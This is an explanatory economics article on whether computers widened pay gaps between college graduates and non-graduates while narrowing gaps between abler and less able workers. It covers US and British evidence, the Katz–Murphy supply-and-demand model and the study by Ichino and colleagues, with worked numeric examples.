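# Skill-biased and skill-leveling technological change: what computers did to pay gaps by education and by ability

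## Pay gaps between and within education levels, and what computers could do to them

Skill-biased technological change raises the productivity of more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Skill-leveling change narrows differences in productivity. Since the early 1990s, economists have used the idea of skill-biased change to explain why pay in the United States became much more unequal after 1980. They mainly suspected information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and networks, which spread through workplaces over roughly the same years.

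Much of the later disagreement arises because "skill" can mean several things. Nearly every labour survey records education, but few record cognitive ability, as measured by general tests of reasoning, verbal and numerical skill. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) note in *Equalizer or amplifier?* that until recently most research therefore treated education as the only measure of skill. That research covered differences between graduates and non-graduates in much more depth than differences between more and less able people with the same schooling.

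### Two gaps that can move in opposite directions

The gap between education levels is usually called the college premium, which is the pay of college graduates relative to that of high school graduates, expressed as a ratio or as a difference in logarithms. A difference of 0.40 in logs, or 40 log points, means one group earns about 49% more than the other. The gap within education levels is called residual inequality, which is the spread of pay that remains among workers with the same education, experience and other recorded traits. Differences in ability are one source of that spread.

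Nothing forces the two gaps to move together. Take four workers with invented hourly wages:

| | Before computers | After computers |
|---|---|---|
| Abler graduate | $30 | $36 |
| Less able graduate | $20 | $30 |
| Abler non-graduate | $24 | $24 |
| Less able non-graduate | $16 | $20 |

Before computers, a degree raises pay by 25% at either level of ability, and higher ability raises it by 50% at either level of education. Afterwards, a degree raises pay by 50% and higher ability raises it by only 20%. Pay rises most for the less able graduate and stays the same for the abler non-graduate. The ratio of the highest pay to the lowest falls only from 1.88 to 1.8, so someone who looked only at overall inequality would conclude that very little had changed.

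Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2026) define the two kinds of change formally in *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage*. They write a(k, j) for the productivity of workers with education k (1 for college graduates, 0 for high school graduates) in ability group j. A technological change is education-biased if a(1, j)/a(0, j) rises or stays the same in every ability group. It is ability-biased if a(k, i)/a(k, j) rises or stays the same at both levels of education whenever group i is abler than group j. If the wages in the table equal productivity, the first ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and the second falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the change is biased towards education and against ability.

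Wages need not track productivity this closely, since a growing supply of graduates can push their relative pay down while technology pushes it up. Averages can also mislead when people move between groups. Suppose the less able non-graduate in the first column takes a degree and now earns $20, as the less able graduate does. The three graduates now earn $23.33 on average, and the one remaining non-graduate earns $24. The premium in average pay has fallen from 25% to slightly below zero, yet a degree still adds 25% to the pay of anyone who gets one. Economists call this a composition effect, a change in a group's average or spread caused by who is in the group rather than by how employers pay its members.

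### The price of a skill and the amount of it

A wider spread of pay among equally educated workers could mean that employers pay more for skill. It could also mean that workers have come to differ more in how much skill they have. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S*, start from a formula that keeps the two apart. They take the part of a worker's log pay that education, experience and race do not account for, and write it as

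log pay residual = return × skill + noise.

Skill here is unobserved skill, whatever makes a worker lastingly more productive but does not appear in the data. The return is its price, the extra log pay that one more unit brings, and it can differ from year to year. Noise covers temporary luck and errors in recording pay. If noise is unrelated to skill, the variance of the residuals is

return² × variance of skill + variance of noise,

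and any of the three quantities on that line can raise it.

Suppose one worker's skill is one unit above average, another's is one unit below, and each unit of skill has a return of 0.2 in log pay. Their log pay differs by 0.4, so the first earns about 49% more. If the return rises to 0.3, the difference becomes 0.6, or about 82%. The difference also becomes 0.6 if the return stays at 0.2 and the workers' skills move to one and a half units above and below average. A survey that samples different people each year gives the same figures in both cases.

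The distinction also matters between education groups, though the arithmetic differs. Blundell, Green and Jin (2021), in *The UK as a Technological Follower*, describe workers as supplying "efficiency units" of labour. An abler worker supplies more units per hour, and pay is the number of units times the market price of one. If the price of graduates' units rises by 10%, every graduate earns 10% more. This raises the college premium but leaves the ratio of one graduate's pay to another's unchanged. For the return to skill among graduates to change, in the sense of the formula above, abler workers must differ in more than how many units of the same labour they supply. Lochner and colleagues point out that a changing return fits models in which workers of different skill are imperfect substitutes or take on different tasks.

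### Cranes and hammers

Bigoni and colleagues use physical strength to illustrate how a machine could alter the return to a skill. With a lever or a crane, a weak person can lift almost as much as a strong one. A hammer or a sword widens the gap between them, because the stronger person can wield it faster and for longer.

Suppose one person can lift 60 kilograms bare-handed and another can lift 30, a ratio of two to one. If a crane adds 1,000 kilograms to what each can lift, the ratio drops to 1.03. The crane replaces strength, so the operator's own strength hardly matters. Now suppose the stronger person can also drive twice as many nails as the weaker one, and a hammer multiplies both people's output by ten. The difference in nails grows, but the ratio stays at two to one. Economists compare pay in ratios or logs, so they would see no change. For pay ratios, a tool complements strength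 only if it multiplies the stronger person's output by more. If it multiplies the stronger person's output by twelve and the weaker person's by eight, the ratio rises to three to one.

Computers can reduce the advantage of having one skill and increase the advantage of having another. Accounting software removes most of the advantage of someone who adds columns of figures quickly and accurately. The same software may make an accountant's training worth more, because the accountant now spends the day interpreting accounts instead of compiling them. Adding columns is a routine task, meaning that a worker can do it by following explicit rules and a programmer can therefore automate it. Whether computers widened or narrowed a given pay gap depends on which of these effects was larger for the skill in question.

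### What happened to pay

*Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) reports that wage inequality in the United States rose substantially from 1980 to about 2015 and has narrowed modestly since. It remains high by historical standards. The college premium dipped in the 1970s, when a large wave of graduates entered the labour market, and then climbed steeply. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) compares the weekly earnings of full-time workers who have a college degree but no higher degree with those of full-time workers who have only a high school diploma. It estimates that the gap was about 47% in 1961 and 75% in 2023. Most of the growth came between 1980 and 2000, and the gap then moved between 67% and 80% with no clear trend.

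The pay gap between college and high school graduates grew differently among men and women. After 1980, real earnings mostly fell for male high school graduates and rose for male college graduates. Among women, both groups' earnings rose, and college graduates' earnings rose faster until about 2000.

Economists disagree somewhat about when the American premium stopped growing. Katz finds that it rose until 2015 and then stayed flat, whereas Bengali and colleagues see little change after the early 2000s. They also find a slight increase since the pandemic, while an earlier study by Autor, Dube and McGrew found faster wage gains for less educated workers. Bengali and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because they used weekly earnings and the earlier study used hourly pay. Differences of this size matter little for the long rise, but they make it unwise to draw strong conclusions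 from any single recent year.

Pay also became more unequal among Americans with the same education. Lochner and colleagues find that the variance of men's wages grew substantially from 1970 to 2012, both between and within groups defined by education, experience and race. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33% from 2000 to 2023, so an account of computers and pay that covers only the college premium leaves out most of the growth since 2000. In the slides for the same talk, Katz names growing inequality among the college-educated, including the rise of the top 1%, as the other major component since 1980.

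In Britain, by contrast, the ratio of graduates' median hourly pay to that of people with secondary qualifications, holding age constant, stayed flat from 1993 to 2016 for both men and women, after rising substantially in earlier years. Ichino and colleagues find the same pattern across birth cohorts when they compare lifetime earnings instead of hourly wages. In 1993, 11% of people in Britain held a university degree, and Blundell and colleagues show that the share had doubled by 2006 and tripled by 2016. An increase that large should have lowered graduates' relative pay, so something must have offset the extra supply, and the rival accounts differ over what it was.

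The graduate pay gap may not have stayed flat since 2007. Blundell and colleagues find a decline after 2010, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Cruder figures show a larger decline. In the Department for Education's *Graduate labour market statistics*, the median full-time salary of working-age graduates in England was £30,000 in 2007, against about £19,500 for non-graduates. In 2024 the figures were £42,000 and £30,500, so the gap shrank from roughly 54% to 38%. It narrowed because graduates' pay fell after the department's adjustment for inflation, while non-graduates' pay was about the same in 2024 as in 2007. These data are weaker evidence than the hourly series because they do not adjust for age or school results, they compare graduates with everyone without a degree, and falling response rates have made the underlying survey less reliable. But other data also show a decline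 among young people. HESA, the UK's Higher Education Statistics Agency, and Warwick University compared people at age 26 and found a graduate premium of 19% for those born in 1970 and 11% for those born in 1990.

The graduate pay premium has also fallen in some other rich countries. In *Working in an Immaterial World*, O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026) find that the premium of graduates over all other workers, averaged across the United States, the UK and six EU countries, fell from 54 log points in 2000 to 40 in 2019. Between 1995–2005 and 2006–2019, it fell from 70 to 46 log points in the Netherlands and from 60 to 38 in Italy, and these two countries account for about three quarters of the fall in a simple average. The premium fell from 53 to 49 in the UK and hardly changed in Germany and the United States. In Australia, graduates' hourly pay advantage over people with no qualification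 beyond school rose from 40% in 2001 to 53% in 2010, then fell to 38% by 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study* (2026).

Generative AI cannot have started these trends. The eight-country average began to fall in the early 2000s, and Bengali points out in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* that the American plateau also predates the recent AI tools.

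### When computers reached workplaces

The US Census Bureau began surveying computer use in 1984, and by 1993 close to half of American workers used a computer on the job. By 2003 the share was 55.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005), so much of the growth in personal computer use came before the mid-1990s. The internet came later and spread faster. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that the internet took about five years from its first mass-market product to reach a rate of use that personal computers took about twelve years to reach. In 2003, 41.7% of American workers went online or used e-mail at work.

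In the same 2003 survey, 83.8% of workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree used a computer at work, compared with 42.2% of high school graduates and 15.7% of those who had not finished high school. We would expect this pattern if computers complement education, but it does not show that college graduates benefited, because they would also be the main users of computers that replaced part of their work.

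Bigoni and colleagues use year of birth to measure exposure to computers in Britain. People born between 1940 and 1954 spent most of their careers with little ICT, while those born in 1955–1969 and 1970–1984 were increasingly exposed to computers and the internet. This approach allows comparisons of whole working lives, but it mixes the effects of computers with those of everything else that changed between generations.

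### Four accounts

Economists have explained these trends in four main ways. The best-known account holds that computers raised the reward for every kind of skill, so graduates pulled ahead of non-graduates and the more skilled pulled ahead within each group. Ichino and colleagues argue instead that computers favoured graduates but narrowed the productivity gap between abler and less able people with the same education. A third group looks at tasks and expects workers to gain or lose depending on whether computers take over what they do or help them with the rest. Others, including Card and DiNardo (2002) in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, doubt that computers explain much of the change. Economists who share this doubt point to minimum wages and unions, the supply of graduates, and shifts in who goes to college.

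## The view that computers raised the reward to skill of every kind

Young American college graduates earned 1.44 times as much as young high school graduates in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. College graduates' share of all hours worked also rose, from 13.0% in 1963 to 26.3% in 1987. When the price and the quantity of something rise together, demand for it has probably grown, and in the best-known account of American pay, computers were a large part of the reason. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) is the source of these figures and of the equation on which most later work in this tradition is based.

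### Supply, demand and the college premium

The equation starts from an economy that makes its output, Q, with S graduates and U non-graduates:

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a and b are the productivity of each kind of worker, α is the share of work that goes to graduates, and ρ determines how easily one kind can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the relative use of the two kinds of worker when their relative wage changes by one percent.

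Suppose employers pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. The wage ratio is then the ratio of the two derivatives of Q:

graduate wage / non-graduate wage = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(−1/σ).

Taking logs gives

log college premium = (1/σ) × [D − log(S/U)],

where D, the demand shift, equals σ log[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) log(a/b). More graduates push the premium down, and a higher D pushes it up. If σ is above one, technology that makes graduates relatively more productive raises D. If σ is below one, the same technology lowers graduates' relative pay, because their extra output is worth little without more non-graduates to work alongside them.

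Nobody can observe D directly. Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a constant rate and fitted the equation to annual survey data for 1963–1987:

log premium = −0.709 × log relative supply + 0.033 × year + constant.

Since 0.709 is 1/σ, the elasticity is about 1.41, and a 10% increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by about 7%. Multiplying 0.033 by 1.41 gives demand growth of about 4.7% a year, compared with supply growth of 4.5%, so the two trends nearly cancel over the whole period. Supply grew unusually fast in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and slowly in the 1980s, when the premium rose. The equation's main attraction is that it accounts for both decades without any change in the pace of technology.

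The equation explained 52% of the variation in the premium and fit poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 annual observations, each closely related to the one before. The elasticity determines what the data imply about technology. If it is one or less, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily. If it is higher, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s.

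D also picks up anything else that changes the relative demand for graduates, such as trade. Katz and Murphy calculated that about a third of the growth in demand came from the expansion of industries and occupations that employ many graduates. Trade in manufactured goods had little effect until the large deficits of the 1980s, and even then its effect was small compared with the growth in supply. Most of the increase in demand happened within detailed industries and occupations, where new technology was an obvious possible cause.

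### The race between education and technology

Goldin and Katz (2007), in *Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure*, extended the analysis to 1915–2005 and described a race between education, which supplies skilled workers, and technology, which raises demand for them. They estimated an elasticity of 1.64.

From 1980 to 2005, the relative supply of college workers grew by 2.27% a year and the college premium by 0.90% a year. Rearranging the equation gives

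demand growth = 1.64 × 0.90 + 2.27 ≈ 3.75% a year.

From 1960 to 1980, supply grew by 3.89% a year and the premium did not rise, so demand must have been growing at roughly the same rate as it did later. If supply had kept growing at 3.89% after 1980, the premium would have changed by (3.75 − 3.89)/1.64, or about −0.09% a year. Over 25 years it would have fallen by 2 log points, but it rose by more than 22.

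Growth in the supply of educated workers slowed mainly because schooling rose less from one generation of Americans to the next. Those born in 1950 spent 4.67 more years in education than those born in 1900, but those born in 1975 spent only 0.74 more years than those born in 1950. Goldin and Katz attribute only 14% of the slowdown in supply to immigration. In a 2025 comparison of the years since 1980 with 1939–1979, Katz attributes about three quarters of the change to slower growth in supply and one quarter to faster growth in demand.

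Goldin and Katz, leading advocates of skill-biased change, trace rising demand for educated workers back at least a century, through the electrification of factories. They argue that computers kept demand growing at about its old rate while the supply of graduates fell behind. This claim is more modest than the claim that a computer revolution caused the surge in inequality, and it is easier to defend. Goldin and Katz acknowledge that the fast growth in demand they find in the 1980s could partly reflect weaker unions and a minimum wage that lost value to inflation.

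### Did computer-intensive industries hire more graduates?

The equation does not include computers. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) looked for the effect of computers by comparing industries. If computers raise the demand for graduates, the industries that adopted them fastest should have shifted fastest towards graduates.

Graduates' share of employment grew faster in industries where computer use spread faster. Across 191 industries, each extra 10-percentage-point rise in the share of workers using a computer between 1984 and 1993 was associated with an extra rise of 0.15 percentage points a year in graduates' share. That adds up to about 2 percentage points over the 14 years from 1979 to 1993, the period for which Autor and colleagues measured employment. The share of workers with only a high school diploma fell by an extra 0.30 points a year. Graduates' share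 rose by 0.36 points a year in the average industry, but the fitted line implies a rise of only 0.03 points a year in an industry where computer use did not grow. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that computers could account for nearly all of the rise in graduates' share.

The link between computerisation and graduates' rising share of the wage bill could have other explanations. An industry might buy computers because it has hired graduates, or it might have been moving towards graduates for decades for some unrelated reason. Autor and colleagues checked the second possibility in data from the 1960s, before personal computers. The industries that later computerised fastest were already increasing graduates' share of the wage bill faster than others, but the link was about half as strong as in the 1980s and a quarter as strong as in 1990–1996. Some of the link therefore predates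 the personal computer, although large firms had begun using mainframes by then.

To check for reverse causation, they tested whether computer investment came first. In industries that spent more per worker on computing equipment in the five years before a decade began, graduates' share of the wage bill rose faster during that decade. In a separate analysis of 450 manufacturing industries, with white-collar staff as a proxy for educated workers, computer investment could account for roughly a third of the acceleration between the 1970s and the 1980s. Imports and outsourcing production abroad were weaker predictors. In a working-paper version, Autor and colleagues (1997) estimated that computers contributed "as much as 30-50%" of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

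The published paper concludes only that whatever caused the shift towards graduates was concentrated in the most computer-intensive industries. This is strong circumstantial evidence, stronger than Krueger's earlier finding that people who use computers at work earn more than similar people who do not. But all of this evidence concerns education or occupation. The industry data contain no measure of ability, so they cannot show whether employers also came to favour the more able of two graduates.

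### Why cheaper computers might favour educated workers

Economists call the proposed mechanism capital-skill complementarity, an idea from Zvi Griliches in 1969. It means that equipment replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones. For example, design software might let each engineer at a firm test ten versions of a part in the time it once took to test two, while replacing the people who drew the plans by hand. As software gets cheaper, the firm buys more of it and wants more engineers and fewer drawing staff.

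This version of the theory is easier to test because investment in equipment, unlike D, can be measured. Taniguchi and Yamada (2021), in *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, used data from 14 OECD countries between 1970 and 2005, as ICT equipment rose from at most 2.4% of capital to between 5% and 21%. They split changes in the wage premium of college graduates over everyone else into the effects of the relative number of graduates, the amount of ICT equipment per graduate, and a remainder for unmeasured technology.

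Taniguchi and Yamada found that ICT equipment substitutes for non-graduates much more readily than for graduates. In most of the 14 countries, the resulting boost to graduates' pay was large enough to account for a rise in the graduate premium. Yet the premium clearly rose in only five, including the United States and Germany. It showed no clear trend in six, including Britain, and fell in the other three. Taniguchi and Yamada reconcile these differences with similar technology in every country by pointing out that the supply of graduates grew at different rates. In their model, an extra graduate lowers the premium both by adding to supply and by leaving less equipment for each graduate.

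The comparison across countries makes this better evidence than a single American time series and shows why a flat premium, like Britain's, does not refute the view. Still, the estimate depends on the assumed form of the production function and treats all graduates as one kind of labour.

### Where the equation stops fitting

Assuming an elasticity of 1.4, Autor and colleagues calculated that demand for college-educated workers grew by about 4.7% a year in the 1980s but only 2.1% to 3.0% a year from 1990 to 1996, depending on the data. This slowdown was an early problem for the view, and it surprised them because computers were still spreading. Bengali and colleagues note that the standard model described the premium accurately into the 1990s but has predicted too high a premium since. In 2008 Autor, Katz and Kearney made the model fit again by letting demand growth slow after 1992. Their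 adjustment is a reasonable description of what happened, but choosing the date after seeing the data does not explain why demand slowed.

Katz finds that the framework, with adjustments of this kind, mostly works until around 2015. It then fails to predict the plateau in the premium, and its predictions are furthest off after the pandemic. He lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons. Remote work could matter if graduates accept lower pay to work from home, since about 40% of college-educated workers still work remotely, compared with fewer than 10% of those with only a high school education.

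The supply of graduates is unlikely to explain why the college premium stopped rising. The Minneapolis Fed points out that the growing number of graduates held down their pay by about as much in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, as in the 2010s, when it was not. It favours the explanation that employers have become more able to replace graduates with other workers. The Cleveland Fed (2025) estimates instead that the efficiency of college-educated labour relative to other labour has not grown since about 2000, so that technological progress has been neutral between the two groups. If that is right, two decades of faster computers, the internet and smartphones did not raise graduates' relative productivity, and anyone who believes in skill-biased change has to explain why computers favoured graduates in 1985 but not in 2010.

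### Faster change and the reward to ability

The reward to skill may depend on how quickly technology is changing rather than on how advanced it is. Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed such a theory in *Ability-Biased Technological Transition, Wage Inequality, and Economic Growth* (2000). In their model, new technology makes part of what workers know obsolete, and abler workers lose less because they adapt more easily.

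Suppose two graduates are equally productive once they know a system well. With each change of system, the more able one loses 5% of a year's output and the other loses 15%. With one change a year, they produce 95% and 85% of a full year's output, so the more able one produces 12% more. With two changes a year, they produce 90% and 70%, and the gap is 29%. If the pace then drops back to one change a year, the gap returns to 12%, even though the technology has improved.

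The same reasoning applies to people without degrees, so faster change widens pay gaps within both education groups. It also widens the gap between the groups and leads more people to get an education. In Galor and Moav's model, the average pay of unskilled workers also falls temporarily, and productivity growth temporarily slows. Both effects resemble the American record, since real earnings of male high school graduates mostly fell after 1980 and American growth slowed in the 1970s.

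*New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) applies a similar idea to education, assuming that graduates adapt better to new technology. In its model, the creation of new technologies speeds up from the 1970s and slows in the 2000s. As a result, the college premium rises by 25 log points between 1980 and 2010, then flattens and starts to fall, as it does in the data. This fits the plateau better than a constant trend does. But the premium has made only one such turn since 1980, and many other things also sped up and then slowed down over those decades.

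The most suggestive early evidence on ability was the spread of pay among people with the same education and experience. Katz and Murphy found that, from 1963 to 1987, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of this residual pay grew by 26 log points among men and 21 among women. Juhn, Murphy and Pierce interpreted the wider spread as a higher price for unobserved skill. On that reading, demand for every kind of skill was already rising in the 1970s, and a glut of graduates hid the effect on the college premium until the 1980s. Katz and Murphy thought steady growth in demand for skill was consistent with the trends in both residual inequality and the college premium. But because residual inequality began to grow in the early 1970s, when the college premium was falling, they concluded that the two were at least partly separate phenomena.

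The supply-and-demand equation cannot show whether computers raised the reward to ability, because it treats graduates as supplying different amounts of the same labour at a single price. Predicting that they did requires a further assumption, either that abler workers adapt faster, as in Galor and Moav, or that they get more out of computers. Autor and colleagues mention a version of the second idea from Timothy Bresnahan, who argued that computers complement workers with stronger cognitive and social skills because firms can use the extra information to tailor products and design new ones.

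Under either assumption, the view predicts that as computers spread, more able people became more productive relative to less able people with the same education, among both graduates and non-graduates. Where pay follows productivity, a given advantage in cognitive test scores should therefore have come to raise pay by a larger percentage. Galor and Moav's version also predicts that the reward to ability grew most when new technology was arriving fastest, and stopped growing or declined once the pace slowed.

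## The view that computers favoured graduates but narrowed the gap between abler and less able workers

In an August 2026 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Ichino and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ability. They compare Britons born between 1940 and 1954 with those born between 1970 and 1984. They estimate that, from the earlier group to the later one, graduates' productivity advantage over non-graduates of the same ability grew, as the best-known account predicts, but abler people's advantage over less able people with the same education shrank. They attribute both changes to computers.

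### How a computer can lend ability

The mechanism comes from Levy and Murnane's *With What Skills Are Computers a Complement?* (1996). As Ichino and colleagues describe it, a computer adds to a person's own ability in tasks that need cognitive skill, so less able people may gain more. In their example, two architects have the same degree but differ in ability. Computer-aided design may have helped the less able architect more, because the abler one needed less help.

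An invented example shows how software could narrow the gap between abler and less able workers. Suppose two architects each need 40 hours to draw a set of plans, plus an hour to correct each mistake. The abler one makes 5 mistakes and the other makes 20, so they need 45 and 60 hours, and the abler one gets through 33% more work. If software catches four out of five mistakes as they happen, the architects have one and four left to correct. They then need 41 and 44 hours, and the abler one's advantage falls to 7%.

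Both architects now work faster, but an assistant without a degree who used to copy out their plans gains nothing if the software does the copying. The same program can therefore widen the gap between graduates and non-graduates while narrowing the gap among graduates. Computers could also narrow the gap among non-graduates, since a till that works out the change is most useful to a shop assistant who is bad at arithmetic.

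Computers do not necessarily narrow the gap between abler and less able workers. Design software might widen it by letting an abler architect attempt buildings that a less able one could never have conceived. Ichino and colleagues cite studies in which surgical robots and AI assistants mostly helped weaker performers, but their own argument concerns whole careers and depends on estimates from British earnings.

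### Six kinds of worker

Katz and Murphy's equation has two kinds of labour. Ichino and colleagues use six, dividing both graduates and non-graduates into three ability groups. The economy's output is

Q = A × [Σ a(k, j) × x(k, j)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The sum runs over the six kinds of worker. As before, k is 1 for graduates and 0 for non-graduates, and ability group j runs from 1 (the least able) to 3. The number of workers of each kind is x(k, j), their productivity weight is a(k, j), general productivity is A, and ρ has the same role as in Katz and Murphy's equation. The six weights always add up to one, so they measure only relative progress, and a group whose weight falls may still have become more productive in absolute terms.

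The definitions of education bias and ability bias apply to these weights. Technological change is biased against ability if the weights of abler groups fall relative to those of less able groups with the same education.

Nobody can observe the weights, but pay and the number of workers reveal them if employers pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. Pay is then

w(k, j) = A^ρ × Q^(1 − ρ) × a(k, j) × x(k, j)^(ρ − 1).

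A and Q are the same for everyone, so they cancel when we divide one group's pay by another's. For graduates and non-graduates in the same ability group, rearranging gives

a(1, j)/a(0, j) = college premium × (graduation odds)^(1 − ρ),

where the odds are the number of graduates for each non-graduate. The ratio of abler to less able workers has the same form, with their relative pay in place of the premium and their relative numbers in place of the odds.

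The number of workers in each group matters, as in Katz and Murphy's equation, because if a group grows and its relative pay does not fall, employers' demand for it must have grown.

### A worked case, and one that does not work

Ichino and colleagues set ρ at 0.584, a figure implied by David Card and Thomas Lemieux's estimate for Britain in 2001. The elasticity of substitution is then 1/(1 − 0.584), or about 2.4. In the middle ability group of the youngest generation, graduates' lifetime earnings were 1.30 times those of non-graduates, and there were 0.47 graduates for every non-graduate. The ratio of weights is therefore

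1.30 × 0.47^0.416 ≈ 1.30 × 0.73 ≈ 0.95,

which matches the published estimate. A ratio below one does not mean that these graduates are less productive than non-graduates. They earn 30% more, but the model attributes all of that advantage to their scarcity. If there were as many graduates as non-graduates in this group, they would earn about 5% less.

The same calculation matches the published ratios less closely for the other two groups. For the most able, a premium of 1.25 and odds of 1.26 give 1.38, against a published ratio of 1.34. For the least able, a premium of 1.30 and odds of 0.19 give 0.65, against a published ratio of 0.55. With the same odds, a ratio of 0.55 would mean that the least able graduates earn 10% more than similar non-graduates, rather than 30% more.

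The mismatch arises because Ichino and colleagues estimate seven parameters together for each generation: the three ratios, and four that describe how ability and family background affect the chance of getting a degree. They pick the values that come closest to matching ten facts, which are the premium and the odds in each ability group, and the average ability and social disadvantage of graduates and of non-graduates. Seven parameters cannot usually match ten facts exactly. Ichino and colleagues describe the overall fit as quite satisfactory, but it is clearly poor for the least able group, so the size of the estimates for that group deserves less trust.

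### Tests and earnings

Ichino and colleagues use data from Understanding Society, a survey that follows a representative sample of British households. They study 17,890 white people born in the UK between 1940 and 1984 who had at least the school qualifications needed to apply to university, so the non-graduates in the study had these qualifications but no degree. Of these 17,890 people, 4,716 were born in 1940–1954, 6,922 in 1955–1969 and 6,252 in 1970–1984.

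Between 2011 and 2013, these people took six short tests. They recalled a list of words immediately and again after a delay, did subtractions, completed number series, and answered verbal and numerical questions. Ichino and colleagues combined the results into one score, adjusted it for any help people received, and scaled it like an IQ score, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They compared each person only with others born in the same year. The three ability groups are the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the whole population.

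Lifetime earnings are harder to measure because the pay data cover only 2009–2019. Ichino and colleagues estimated how hourly pay changes with age for men and women at each level of education, and how far each person's pay was above or below the usual level for their age and group. They then predicted what each person would earn at every age from 18 to 65 in full-time work, and added up the predictions, discounting them by 3% a year.

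To do this, they had to separate the effect of ageing on pay from wage growth across the whole economy. They assumed that age has no effect on pay between 51 and 60, so any growth in a generation's pay at those ages must come from the economy. This assumption follows a common prediction of economic theory that wages level off towards the end of a career.

### Least able graduates gained most

The table gives the ratios for each generation. The last two rows come from dividing one published weight by another.

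| Ratio of productivity weights | Born 1940–1954 | Born 1955–1969 | Born 1970–1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates to non-graduates, lowest third | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Graduates to non-graduates, middle third | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Graduates to non-graduates, highest third | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Highest to lowest third, graduates | 3.28 | 2.58 | 2.51 |
| Highest to lowest third, non-graduates | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.02 |

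The ratio of graduates to non-graduates rose in every ability group from the oldest generation to the youngest, so technological change was education-biased. The rise was steady in the middle third, but the ratio dipped between the first two generations in the highest third and between the last two in the lowest. Both dips are small enough to be due to chance.

In the lowest third, the published ratio differs by 0.10 from the one implied by the premium and the odds of graduating, which is more than the total rise of 0.06. It is still fairly safe to say that the ratio rose, because both the premium and the odds rose in this group, and either change raises the ratio.

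The weight of the ablest third relative to the least able third fell by about a quarter among both graduates and non-graduates. The middle and highest thirds of non-graduates were the only pair of ability groups that did not converge, and their weights were almost equal in all three generations. Ichino and colleagues give standard errors for the ratios of graduates to non-graduates but not for the six weights, so it is hard to judge how precise the ability ratios are.

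The weight of the least able graduates rose by 28%, more than that of any other group. The weight of the least able non-graduates rose by 14%, while that of the ablest graduates fell by 2%. The weights of non-graduates in the middle and highest thirds of ability fell the most, by about 13% and 14%. The ablest non-graduates therefore lost from both the shift towards graduates and the shift towards less able workers.

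Ichino and colleagues find that lifetime earnings followed a similar pattern among graduates, rising markedly for the least able third and falling somewhat for the other two. Among non-graduates, lifetime earnings rose in the lowest and highest thirds and fell in the middle. The college premium therefore grew among the least able and shrank among the ablest. In their account, the overall British premium hardly changed because, although technology favoured graduates, its effects on pay at different levels of ability offset one another.

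The graduate pay premium shrank among the ablest third, even though technology increasingly favoured graduates in that group too. The odds of graduating rose most in this third, and by the youngest generation it had more graduates than non-graduates. In the model, this extra supply lowered graduates' relative pay by more than technology raised it.

Bigoni and colleagues point out that the result is consistent with research finding falling returns to unobserved skill, but fits less well with research finding growing wage inequality among people with the same education.

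### Who became a graduate

The share of British people with a degree rose from 18.2% in the oldest generation to 32.6% in the youngest. The 1963 Robbins Report, which prompted the expansion of universities, had dismissed fears that expansion would lower students' average ability. Ichino and colleagues find that graduates' average ability score fell from 110.3 to 108.2. The top third of the population by ability made up 64% of graduates in the oldest generation and about 56% in the youngest, while the bottom third's share rose from 10% to 13%.

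The average score of non-graduates fell even further, from 101.8 to 97.3. Both averages can fall because the people who moved between the groups had scores between the two averages. Someone with a score of 105 who takes a degree leaves a group with an average of 101.8 and joins one with an average of 110.3, lowering both. More people with low scores also stayed at school long enough to get qualifications, which lowered the non-graduates' average further.

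The difference in average ability between graduates and non-graduates grew from 8.5 points to 10.9. If ability raises pay by roughly the same amount in both groups, this change in composition should have increased the graduate premium. This complicates the common explanation that the premium stayed flat because universities admitted weaker students.

The expansion also favoured people from better-off families. Ichino and colleagues measure disadvantage by parents' schooling and employment and by whether a parent was absent or had died. The share of graduates who were in both the ablest third and the most disadvantaged third of the population fell from 12.8% to 10.4%, while the share in both the least able and most advantaged thirds rose from 5.0% to 6.8%.

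They also simulated a policy that would have produced the same number of graduates in the youngest generation but selected them by ability, regardless of family background. Graduates' average ability would have been 111.7. In the most able third, graduates would have outnumbered non-graduates by almost two to one, and the graduate pay premium would have fallen from 25% to 1%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the premium at a given level of ability can be a poor guide to technology's effect.

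Ichino and colleagues suggest that selection might also explain why the college premium rose in the United States but not in Britain. Caroline Hoxby found in 2009 that at least half of American colleges had become substantially less selective since 1962. If computers helped the least able graduates most, a country whose colleges admitted more such students would have had more graduates who benefited. This is a conjecture, because the study has no data on the ability of Americans. Admitting less able students also lowers graduates' average pay directly.

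### Pay from a single decade

The pay data are the weakest part of the study. They cover 2009 to 2019, when the oldest generation was 55 to 79, the middle one 40 to 64, and the youngest 25 to 49. Some of the oldest had passed 65 before the data begin. Ichino and colleagues have no record of what anyone born in 1950 earned at 30, so they infer it from that person's pay near retirement and from how pay varied with age among people working in the 2010s.

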